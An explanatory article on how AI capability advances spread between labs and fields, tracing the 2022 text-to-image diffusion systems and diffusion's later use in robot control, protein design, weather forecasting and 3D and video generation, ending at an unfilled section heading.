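# How one AI advance speeds progress in other teams and fields, and what open release adds

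## What it means for an AI advance to spread

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability advance is a new method or model that lets a computer do something new, or do an existing task much better or more cheaply. An advance spreads when other teams gain access to it, or when researchers apply it in a field its inventors had not considered. Two recent episodes drew attention to this process. In 2022 several developers produced systems that turn a written description into a convincing image. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well on several tests.

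### Models, weights and compute

Image generators and language models are generative models, programs that learn patterns from existing data and produce new text, images or sound with similar patterns. Today's generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights, some accompanying code and a large enough computer can run the model.

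The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a leading general-purpose model. They first pre-train it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine the base model, partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing one takes far less computation, so people who could not build a model may still be able to adapt one.

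Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop and run AI models. Training uses a great deal of it, each answer from a finished model uses a little more, and researchers' experiments also use it. Compute is one of three inputs to an advance. Buchanan (2020) names all three in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." A team can therefore get ahead by buying more chips, collecting more or better data, or finding a better method.

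Besides the design of the network, methods include ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after pre-training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, their study for the research organisation RAND, reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Developers were also raising the compute behind their leading models about fivefold a year. Combined, these gains increased "effective compute", which is physical compute adjusted for better methods, by a factor of roughly 15 a year.

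Methods spread much more easily than chips, which do work only for whoever controls them. Teams can copy a method with almost no effort, and each team that learns it gets more out of the chips it already has.

### Other teams and other fields

An AI advance spreads to other teams when a second group can do what the first did on the same problem. For example, a rival company builds its own image generator, or a university group trains a small reasoning model. An advance spreads to other fields when people apply it to a different problem, as when a technique for generating pictures helps someone design molecules.

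Advances can move between fields because much of modern AI is built from common parts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a history of growing uniformity. Machine learning gave many applications the same learning algorithms, deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) gave them the same network designs, and foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks, gave them the same model. Foundation models rely on transfer learning, in which what a network has learned on one task, such as recognising objects in photographs, helps it learn another, such as recognising activities in video. When applications share a part, they also share its flaws. Some advances don't spread easily, because a trick that depends on one kind of data or chip may be of little use to anyone else.

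How far AI has spread across the sciences depends on the measure. *From inference to prediction* (2026) cites a study that followed AI through 333 research fields and found it in more than 98% of them by 2021, but being present in a field is a low bar. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) analyzed half a million papers to measure how much scientists use foundation models. In 2024 the adoption rate was highest in linguistics (38%), computer science (19%) and engineering (4.3%), and 17 of the 23 fields had reached 1%. Researchers in every field tended to use models at least three years older than their papers, and in several fields the typical gap was five or six years.

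These figures mostly describe scientists who use a finished model as a tool. A group that instead uses a training method to build a new model for its own subject may start much sooner than its colleagues.

### How a team obtains an advance

Ben Cottier defined four routes in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022 on how models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model of 2020, came to exist at other organisations. ("Diffusion" in the title means spread. It has nothing to do with the image-generation technique of the same name.)

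The most direct route is open publication, where the original developers release a description of a method, a dataset, code or a trained model, or allow someone else to release it. Replication means building a copy. Cottier's strict definition requires the copy to have the same network design, start training from random weights, and score within 2% of the original on the same tests. Researchers also use the word more loosely for any attempt to rebuild a model or reproduce its results from what is known about it. Incremental research makes a relatively small change to an existing method and yields something as good or better. Competitors often prefer it to replication because they have little reason to want an exact copy of an older model.

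In multiple discovery, two teams reach the same result independently, so nothing passes between them. It is on the list because it changes what we should conclude from the other three. If a rival was about to find a method anyway, publishing it sped the rival up only slightly.

An outsider can rarely tell independent discovery from a leak. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic may have worked the laws out themselves. But Buck also mentions that gossip about one AI company reaches the staff of another, so they may have heard about the laws that way.

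Advances also spread through people. Fortune (2026) describes elite researchers swapping between rival labs "at dizzying speed", drawn by pay on the scale of professional sport. Researchers who change jobs remember what worked and, perhaps as usefully, what failed. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in a RAND workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the idea behind the transformer, the network design in most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A team's working habits are harder to transfer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge, and that constant turnover damages both.

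Buck guesses that a well-connected outsider would learn about as much from a job at a leading AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. This suggests that most of the industry's secrets do not stay secret for long, although the guess concerns information useful for making AI safe, and a competitor building a rival product might value the same access quite differently.

Leaks and theft can spread either methods or weights. Methods are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. There is even less evidence about stolen methods. The RAND study collected expert opinion on which channels are feasible, which doesn't show how often anyone has used them.

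In distillation, one team trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This doesn't require a leak or the developer's help, and access to a paid service that returns text can be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier (the best performance of any publicly known model). It also passes on behaviour without the method that produced it, so a team that distils a reasoning model gets a model that reasons in a similar way but may still not know how to train the next one.

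### Degrees of openness

What the original developer chooses to release largely determines which of these routes are available. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, including staged release to gradually larger groups. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and most of the examples below are theirs. The table adds a first row for results that a developer has not announced.

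| What the developer releases | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 | Rely on rumour, or discover the same thing independently |
| A paper, but no access to the model | Google's Flamingo | Try to replicate the result with their own compute and data |
| An application or website | Midjourney v7 | Use the model and study what it produces |
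| A service that other programs can call (an API) | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Build products on the model, test it systematically, collect outputs in bulk |
| An API that allows fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Adapt the model without ever holding its weights |
| The weights | DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 | Run the model privately, inspect it, alter it and, if the licence allows, pass on the altered copy |
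| The weights, training data and code | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 | Repeat the training from the start and change any step of it |

The scale conflates how much a developer reveals about its method with how much access it gives to the model. A detailed paper about a model nobody else can use may help a well-funded rival more than a free chatbot does, but the chatbot may be more useful to a hospital or a small company.

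The biggest change in the table comes with the release of the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and extra processing before and after. With an open-weight model, a user can run any input, see the full set of probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and keep a version that never changes. Providers cannot alter or retire a model that runs on someone else's machine, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as a benefit, but they also cannot recall it.

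Open weights are usually not "open source", though they are often called that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that weights capture what a model has learned. They do not include the training data or code, so an outsider can modify the model but cannot repeat its training. Experts disagree about whether open source AI requires releasing the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that come with complete training data, while the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely cited definition, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the data instead.

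A licence to modify a model is also no use to someone who lacks the means to do so. *When Openness Fails* (2025) describes weights so large that fine-tuning them takes more computing power than most people have. Only a few organisations can change such a model in practice, even though its licence allows anyone to.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which give their holder a working capability at once with no further research, with methods, which have to be applied before they are useful. A team without the chips, data and engineers to apply a method gains nothing from it, but for a team that has them, the method improves every model it trains from then on. The distinction is imperfect because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

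### Fast, sudden and exclusive progress

People who call an episode a breakthrough may mean that progress was fast, that it was sudden, or that one team held a long lead. On a graph of performance over time, with a line for each team, progress is fast if the lines are steep. It is sudden if a line jumps well above its own earlier trend, and a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate is called a discontinuity. A lead is the horizontal distance between two lines, which is the time between one team reaching a given level of performance and the next team reaching it.

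Any combination of speed, suddenness and size of lead can occur. Suppose scores on some test rise by 40 points a year, a little each month, at five companies at once. That progress is fast but not sudden, and no company is far ahead. Or suppose scores stay flat for three years, then rise 50 points at three teams in the same month. That progress is sudden, but the lead is negligible. A team can also stay two years ahead of everyone else while improving slowly and smoothly.

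*More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, a post on an AI risk forum, makes a similar distinction. It adds that if the whole course of development takes little calendar time, a company might gain a decisive lead without any jump, just by keeping its work secret for a few months.

Secrecy can also make steady progress look sudden. Buck reports that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. People at OpenAI could see this progress for months before the public saw each model appear all at once, so a graph based on release dates would show the progress later than it happened.

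With the three claims separated, the remaining causal question is whether a single advance raises the rate of progress elsewhere, and whether open release changes that effect. Timing alone cannot answer this, because rivals who improve soon after an advance may have learned from it or may have been about to improve anyway. An advance can also help a team catch up without raising its rate of progress. The team might read a rival's paper, gain six months and then continue at its old pace. To raise the rate, the advance has to keep helping, for instance by making every later experiment cheaper or by letting many more people run experiments.

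Open release could help the leading AI developer as well as its followers. Rethink Priorities says that one of the main effects of spread is that the leader can use what other developers share. Openness might therefore narrow the leader's advantage, speed up its progress, or do both.

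## Why several teams reached high-quality image generation at once in 2022

Four image generators appeared between April and August 2022: OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney from a small company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion from the start-up Stability AI and its partners. That October, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote that the teams had developed them simultaneously, and that this is common because people working on the same problem notice the same good ideas within a few months of each other. In this case the ideas were diffusion, which was already gaining momentum, and a technique called classifier-free guidance, which Irpan considered the key piece.

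Another possible explanation is that OpenAI succeeded first and the other teams copied its work. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what parts the systems had and when each became public.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, published the idea in 2015, inspired by the physics of ink spreading through water. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, the early images looked worse than those of rival methods and took much too long to produce. In 2019 Yang Song, a Stanford doctoral student, and his adviser published a closely related method. Song had never heard of diffusion models, and learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him.

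Jonathan Ho, at the University of California, Berkeley, then combined the two lines of work. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained their network by taking an image, choosing one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixing each pixel value with random noise:

noisy value = a × original value + b × noise

Here a² + b² = 1, and b grows with the noise level. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

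loss = average of (added noise − predicted noise)²

where the average covers all pixels, images, noise levels and random draws. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts noise of −0.7, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09.

The program starts an image by filling a grid with pure noise. It then has the network predict the noise, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise from the grid, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 such steps.

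The loss above is simpler than the one their theory called for, which gave some noise levels more weight than others. Dropping those weights shifted training toward heavily noised images and improved the results. On a standard collection of small pictures, the model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

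Ho and colleagues published their code, and other groups soon made image generation faster. In October 2020, Song, Meng and Ermon showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* how to generate images 10 to 50 times faster without changing the training procedure. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), from OpenAI, used a different method to cut the number of generation steps about tenfold. By early 2021 a competent team could build a good image generator from published papers, but it still needed a way to tell the generator what to draw.

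### Steering an image with words

In early 2021, OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced CLIP, a model that links pictures and language. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One half of CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they do not, so CLIP can score how well any picture fits any description.

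OpenAI let the public download trained CLIP models, and in 2021 hobbyists began using them to generate images. Katherine Crowson connected one to a diffusion model, so that each step adjusted the image to better match the caption. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) credit the online AI art community with promising early results from this approach.

The nudging was a variation on classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI introduced in May 2021. In that method, a separate network trained to recognise objects in noisy images pushes the picture towards the desired category. Ho, who had moved to Google, and his colleague Tim Salimans removed the need for the separate network. They presented a short version of their work at a 2021 workshop and released the full paper in July 2022. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes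 how to train one network to predict noise both with and without a label, by hiding the label at random.

The same trick works with captions. At each step the program makes two predictions of the noise, a conditional one that uses the caption and an unconditional one that ignores it, and combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Take a single pixel value for which the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5. With w = 3, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Setting w to 1 would return the ordinary conditional prediction of 0.5, so a larger w exaggerates whatever difference the caption makes. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is one lower, and the same setting is w = 2.)

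Exaggeration produces images that fit the caption better but vary less. If w is too high, the images also become garish. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, traced the garishness to predictions outside the range of valid pixel values, and added a step to Imagen that rescales those predictions.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains why the newer form of guidance produces better images than the older one. A classifier can identify a dog from a few features and ignore the rest of the image, so guidance from it may improve only those features. A diffusion model has to account for the whole image, and so does guidance derived from it.

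### Making large images affordable

Diffusion required a lot of computation because the network had to process every pixel at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest diffusion models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Most of that computation was wasted. Ho and colleagues had already observed that most of the information in their models described details that people can barely see.

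Rombach and colleagues, based mainly at LMU Munich, therefore split the training into two stages. They first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image and a decoder network restores it with little visible loss. They then trained the diffusion model on the compressed images, called latents. To make a new image, the program generates a latent from noise and then runs the decoder once.

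A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 in total. An encoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four values at each position produces a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values. The diffusion model works on this latent instead of the pixels, so it handles 48 times fewer values.

Compressing an image to 48 times fewer values makes the model less than 48 times faster. When Rombach and colleagues tested models that fill in missing parts of pictures, an encoder that reduced the number of values 16-fold made training about three times as fast and generation nearly four times as fast. Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of between four and 16 worked best. A factor of 32 destroyed detail that the decoder could not recover, and a factor of two left training slow.

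OpenAI and Google also reduced the computation needed, but they did it by generating a 64 × 64 pixel image and using two more diffusion models to enlarge it, first to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024. The small image has 12,288 values, so the network that determines the picture's content processes about as many numbers as it would with a compressed image.

### From GLIDE to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI had most of these parts working together by December 2021, when Nichol and colleagues published GLIDE. It combined a diffusion model, a network that processed captions, and classifier-free guidance. OpenAI released a small version trained on filtered data, but not the full model.

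DALL·E 2 followed in April. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes its two stages. One model uses a caption to predict the list of numbers that CLIP would assign to a suitable image, and a modified GLIDE model turns those numbers into a picture. In May, Saharia and colleagues published Imagen, which processes captions with T5, a language model trained only on text. They withheld the code and a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and offensive material in the training data.

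Midjourney entered open beta in July. In mid-August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received Stable Diffusion. The public release came on 22 August, and Stability AI's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* credits it to the company, researchers from LMU Munich and the start-up Runway. A week later, Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) compared it to DALL·E but noted the crucial difference that "they released the whole thing." Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home, and many people began building tools on it.

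| System | Public date | How it reads the caption | How it limits cost | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | December 2021 | A text network trained with the image model | Small image, then enlargement | A smaller model and its code |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | CLIP, plus GLIDE's text network | Small image, then enlargement | A preview service |
| Imagen | May 2022 | T5 | Small image, then enlargement | A paper |
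| Midjourney | July 2022 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A service |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | CLIP's text half | Latent diffusion | Weights and code |

The dates mark different kinds of events, such as a paper's publication or a model's release for download, so the teams may not have succeeded in the order listed. According to Irpan, a model has usually existed for at least a month by the time its paper appears.

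With GLIDE, OpenAI had reached roughly DALL·E 2's level of realism by December 2021, four months before most people noticed the advance. Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare images from the research version of DALL·E 2 with images from the full GLIDE model. People judged DALL·E 2's more realistic 48.9% of the time, which is statistically a tie, although they found its images more varied.

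### Was guidance the key piece?

There is good evidence for Irpan's view that guidance was the decisive part. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE with the same data and roughly the same compute as OpenAI's original DALL·E, an early 2021 system that did not use diffusion. Judges preferred GLIDE's images for realism 87% of the time. More data or compute cannot explain that result, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from guidance and how much from diffusion.

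Rombach and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same text-to-image model with and without guidance. Guidance cut its FID from 23.31 to 12.63, close to GLIDE's 12.24. Saharia and colleagues report that Imagen depends critically on guidance to produce images that match their captions.

The three documented systems of 2022 had diffusion and guidance in common. CLIP mattered less than its fame suggests. Nichol and colleagues found that human judges preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance. Saharia and colleagues trained versions of Imagen that used either CLIP or T5 to read captions, and people preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories of a test set. Latent compression was not essential either, since DALL·E 2 and Imagen did not use it.

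Guidance was also easy to adopt, because the formula fits on one line and a team could add it to a model it had already trained. Nichol and colleagues did this with GLIDE, fine-tuning it with a fifth of the captions left blank. The idea also spread to generators that do not use diffusion, such as Make-A-Scene. Rombach and colleagues cite a Twitter post for the form of guidance used in Make-A-Scene.

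### Parallel work or imitation

Saharia and colleagues, who built Imagen, call DALL·E 2 "concurrent work". The description flatters them, but Imagen's design and timing support it. Imagen lacks DALL·E 2's distinctive feature, an intermediate step that predicts CLIP's numbers for an image, which a copy should have. It was also published the month after DALL·E 2 was announced. In that time the team could hardly have trained three models, the largest for 2.5 million steps on 256 specialised chips, written a test set of 200 prompts, and collected human ratings.

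Stable Diffusion's core is older than DALL·E 2. Rombach and colleagues had published latent diffusion, with code and weights, the previous December.

GLIDE is a much better candidate for the system that others imitated. Imagen came five months later and resembles it closely. Both generate a small image and then enlarge it, use the same guidance method, and adapt a network from earlier OpenAI work. They differ mainly in the component that processes the caption. Google could have read the GLIDE paper and improved on it in five months, but it had less need than most to learn from GLIDE, because Ho and Salimans, who invented the guidance method, were both on the Imagen team.

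The latent diffusion and GLIDE papers appeared on arXiv at the same time, with serial numbers only 11 apart, so latent diffusion cannot have started as a copy of GLIDE. But Rombach and colleagues added the text-to-image model that matched GLIDE later, along with guidance, in an April 2022 revision of their paper. They had developed the compression themselves and taken the guidance from Ho and Salimans.

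These groups had been using each other's ideas for two years. OpenAI built on Ho's work at Berkeley, Ho and Salimans at Google improved on OpenAI's classifier guidance, and OpenAI used the improved version in GLIDE. For DALL·E 2, Ramesh and colleagues borrowed a compute-saving technique from the latent diffusion paper and a faster generation method from Song and colleagues. The teams were also in direct contact. Saharia and colleagues thank OpenAI researchers for supplying GLIDE images and for permission to use images from DALL·E 2.

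The teams therefore finished their systems at about the same time, but they built them from parts they had learned about from each other. This is close to the mechanism Irpan proposed, and it implies that publishing the parts did more to spread the advance than announcing any finished product. Imagen would probably have appeared at about the same time even if OpenAI had kept DALL·E 2 secret. But if Ho and colleagues had kept their 2020 method secret, none of the documented systems would have had the method it was built on, at least until someone else rediscovered it.

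### What stayed private

The teams kept some of their data and models private. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2's image generator on about 250 million images of its own. Ramesh and colleagues report that the production version used a larger dataset, a modified design and longer training. Google drew on 460 million captioned images from internal collections. Neither company released the weights of its best model.

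These secrets gave limited protection because a public substitute existed for the data. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images. The model nearly matched GLIDE's FID with about a quarter as many weights. Google also used LAION data. Compute remained a barrier, but latent diffusion reduced the amount needed.

Several teams got strong results from diffusion at nearly the same time only after Ho and colleagues showed in 2020 that it could produce excellent pictures, which gave well-equipped teams a reason to work on it. Sohl-Dickstein's paper had been public since 2015, but no one turned the idea into a competitive image generator for five years. Irpan's broader rule, that good ideas occur to several teams within months, should be qualified to account for this delay.

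The dates also don't show how much DALL·E 2's reception influenced its rivals' decisions. Its images might have persuaded a manager to publish sooner, or an investor to pay for a longer training run, without changing any team's method. Answering this would require records of when each project and its main training runs began. Midjourney's method is unknown, so its launch date is the only basis for including it in Irpan's list of simultaneous developments.

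## How a method built for images moved into other fields

The noise-removal procedure works on any list of numbers, whether or not they describe pixels. Irpan made this point in October 2022, calling diffusion "a very general idea", and predicted that many people would try it on their own problems and that some would succeed.

Methods crossed between fields in three ways. Some researchers trained new diffusion models on data from their own fields. Others used a finished image model as one component of a larger system. People building image generators also adopted ideas from language models.

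### Robot actions

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, March 2023) applied diffusion to robots that learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times, and a network learns to choose movements from what the cameras show. This is difficult because people do the same task in different ways. To get behind a block, one demonstrator moves the arm around the left side and another goes right. A network trained to minimise its average error may settle on the mean of the two paths and drive the arm into the block.

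Earlier methods tried to represent several options at once. One of the best, LSTM-GMM, described the possible movements as a mixture of bell curves. Another, IBC, learned to score candidate movements, but its training was unstable. A diffusion model represents several options more easily because different starting noise leads to different complete movements, so it goes left on some attempts and right on others.

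Chi and colleagues made two main changes to adapt the image method. The network's output became a short sequence of arm movements, and camera images replaced the caption. The robot carries out part of the sequence (eight steps worked best on most tasks), then looks again and makes a new plan. Chi and colleagues also reused improvements that others had made for pictures. They took their noise schedule from OpenAI's 2021 paper on faster diffusion. The method of Song and colleagues let them generate movements in 10 denoising steps after training with 100, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second.

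On 15 tasks from four existing benchmarks, the success rate rose by an average of 46.9%, in relative terms, over the best earlier method. In a simulated task that involved pushing two blocks into place, for example, success rose from 71% to 94%, a relative gain of 32%.

The gap was wider on a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials after 136 demonstrations, compared with 20% for the best version of LSTM-GMM and 0% for IBC. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older methods, which tend to copy pauses in the demonstrations and get stuck. Researchers usually delete these pauses, but Chi and colleagues left them in because the task required them.

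### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Designers want new shapes, such as one that binds to a chosen spot on a virus. Several groups had tried diffusion on this problem, with little success. Computer checks suggested that few of their designs would fold as intended, and the groups had not tested any in a laboratory.

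In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) suspected that the earlier networks had learned too little about realistic proteins, so they started with RoseTTAFold, which already predicted a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They took known structures, randomly shifted and rotated each amino acid over as many as 200 steps, and fine-tuned the network to recover the originals. The resulting network, RFdiffusion, designs a protein by starting with randomly placed amino acids and gradually arranging them into a plausible shape. A separate network then picks a sequence that should fold into that shape. Starting from RoseTTAFold's weights worked far better than training from scratch for the same length of time.

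The main laboratory test was to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Watson and colleagues made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound. This was roughly 100 times the success rate of their laboratory's earlier method, which used physics-based software called Rosetta and required testing thousands of designs per target.

Diffusion explains only part of the improvement. The team also used AlphaFold2, another structure predictor, to discard unpromising designs before testing, and credits this filter with about a tenfold increase in the success rate. The team estimates that the older method with the same filter would have succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time, depending on the target. Those estimates average 2.6%, which suggests that diffusion itself raised the success rate about sevenfold.

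In a separate computer benchmark of 25 design problems, RFdiffusion solved 23, and the two best earlier methods solved 19 and 15. The University of Washington institute behind RFdiffusion has kept extending the approach, and in November 2025 it published *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues).

### Weather forecasting

Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in next week's forecast, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of many simulations with slightly different starting points. If 40 of 50 simulations produce a storm, the chance of a storm is about 80%. The leading ensemble in 2023 was ENS, a physics-based system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

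Neural networks could already make accurate single forecasts, but they had the same weakness as the robot that averages left and right. A network trained to minimise its squared error predicts something like the mean of all the possible futures, which looks blurry and may not resemble any real weather. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2023) used diffusion to produce sharp individual forecasts. The model takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and cleans up noise to produce the state 12 hours later. It then feeds the result back in, and after 30 rounds it has a 15-day forecast. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so running the model repeatedly produces an ensemble.

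Price and colleagues scored the ensembles with a standard measure of error:

score = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast − forecast|

The first term penalises forecasts that are far from what happened. The second, half the average difference between all pairs of forecasts (including each forecast paired with itself), rewards variety, so a forecaster gains nothing by hiding uncertainty. A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasts are 18 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 21. The first term is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and the second is ½ × 2 = 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

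In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. To test whether any good neural network could have done this, Price and colleagues built an ensemble from GraphCast, their laboratory's earlier single-forecast network, by varying its starting conditions. This ensemble beat ENS on only 27% of those combinations.

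Diffusion soon lost its advantage. The journal version of the GenCast paper, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), appeared in December 2024. Six months later, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, a successor from the same laboratory that does not use diffusion. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%, and was eight times faster because it makes each forecast step in a single pass.

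FGN was trained to minimise the score used in that comparison, which gave it an advantage. But it also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better, and its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. FGN is a larger model, though a smaller version closer to GenCast's size still beat GenCast on nearly everything.

FGN's network is still very similar to GenCast's. Some layers in GenCast receive the current noise level, and Alet and colleagues used the same kind of layer in FGN to feed in 32 random numbers that make each forecast different. FGN therefore reuses part of the design of the image method it replaced. Diffusion also remains competitive elsewhere. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) used a modern variant of it to beat ENS on every headline variable of a standard weather benchmark.

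### Using an image model to make 3D objects and video

The internet has billions of captioned pictures but far fewer 3D models. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, September 2022) showed how to generate 3D objects from text without any 3D training data. A program gradually adjusted a 3D object, using Google's image model Imagen, unchanged, to evaluate pictures of it.

The object is stored as a small neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. From this, a renderer can compute a picture of the object from any angle. The small network starts with random weights, and the program repeats four steps:

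1. Choose a random camera position and light source.
2. Render a picture of the object, 64 pixels on each side.
3. Add random noise to the picture, and have Imagen predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The program adds words such as "back view" to the caption to match the camera's position.
4. Compare the predicted noise with the noise actually added, and adjust the object's weights accordingly.

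Leaving out a factor that depends on the noise level, the adjustment to each weight is

change = −step size × sum over pixels of [(predicted noise − added noise) × effect of the weight on the pixel]

In the earlier training example, a pixel value of 0.5 and noise of −1, mixed in the proportions 0.8 and 0.6, gave −0.2. If Imagen predicts noise of −0.7 for this pixel, the implied clean value is (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.275, which is darker than the actual 0.5. The predicted noise minus the added noise is −0.7 − (−1) = 0.3. Because this difference is positive, the program adjusts the weights to darken the pixel. Over 15,000 rounds, which took about an hour and a half on four specialised chips, these small corrections from many angles shape an object that looks right from every side.

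The best earlier approach, Dream Fields, worked similarly but used CLIP as the critic. Jain connected the two lines of work, having led Dream Fields and co-written the 2020 diffusion paper with Ho. Poole and colleagues compared the systems on 153 captions by testing how often a version of CLIP could match a rendered object to its caption.

On coloured pictures, the DreamFusion team's improved version of Dream Fields scored 78.6%, slightly above DreamFusion's 75.1%. With the colour removed and only the shape left, Dream Fields fell to 1.3% and DreamFusion to 42.5%, which showed that Dream Fields had mostly produced convincing pictures on the surface of poor shapes.

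DreamFusion's objects lacked fine detail because Imagen's base model only handles small images. *Magic3D* (2022), which appeared two months later, made a rough object first and then switched to a latent diffusion model that works at higher resolution to refine it. A team that reuses an image model this way can also benefit when someone builds a better one.

Developers built early video generators by extending image models. In September 2022, Singer, Polyak and colleagues at Meta built Make-A-Video from a trained text-to-image model. They added layers that connect neighbouring frames and trained the enlarged network on videos without captions. The image model already linked words to appearances, so it only had to learn from the videos how things move.

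On a standard collection of action clips, Make-A-Video's statistical distance from real video was 367, compared with 702 for the earlier system CogVideo. But CogVideo was also built from an image model, so the comparison does not show how much starting from one helps. Irpan's impression at the time was that this approach worked better than training a video diffusion model directly.

### What image generators took from language models

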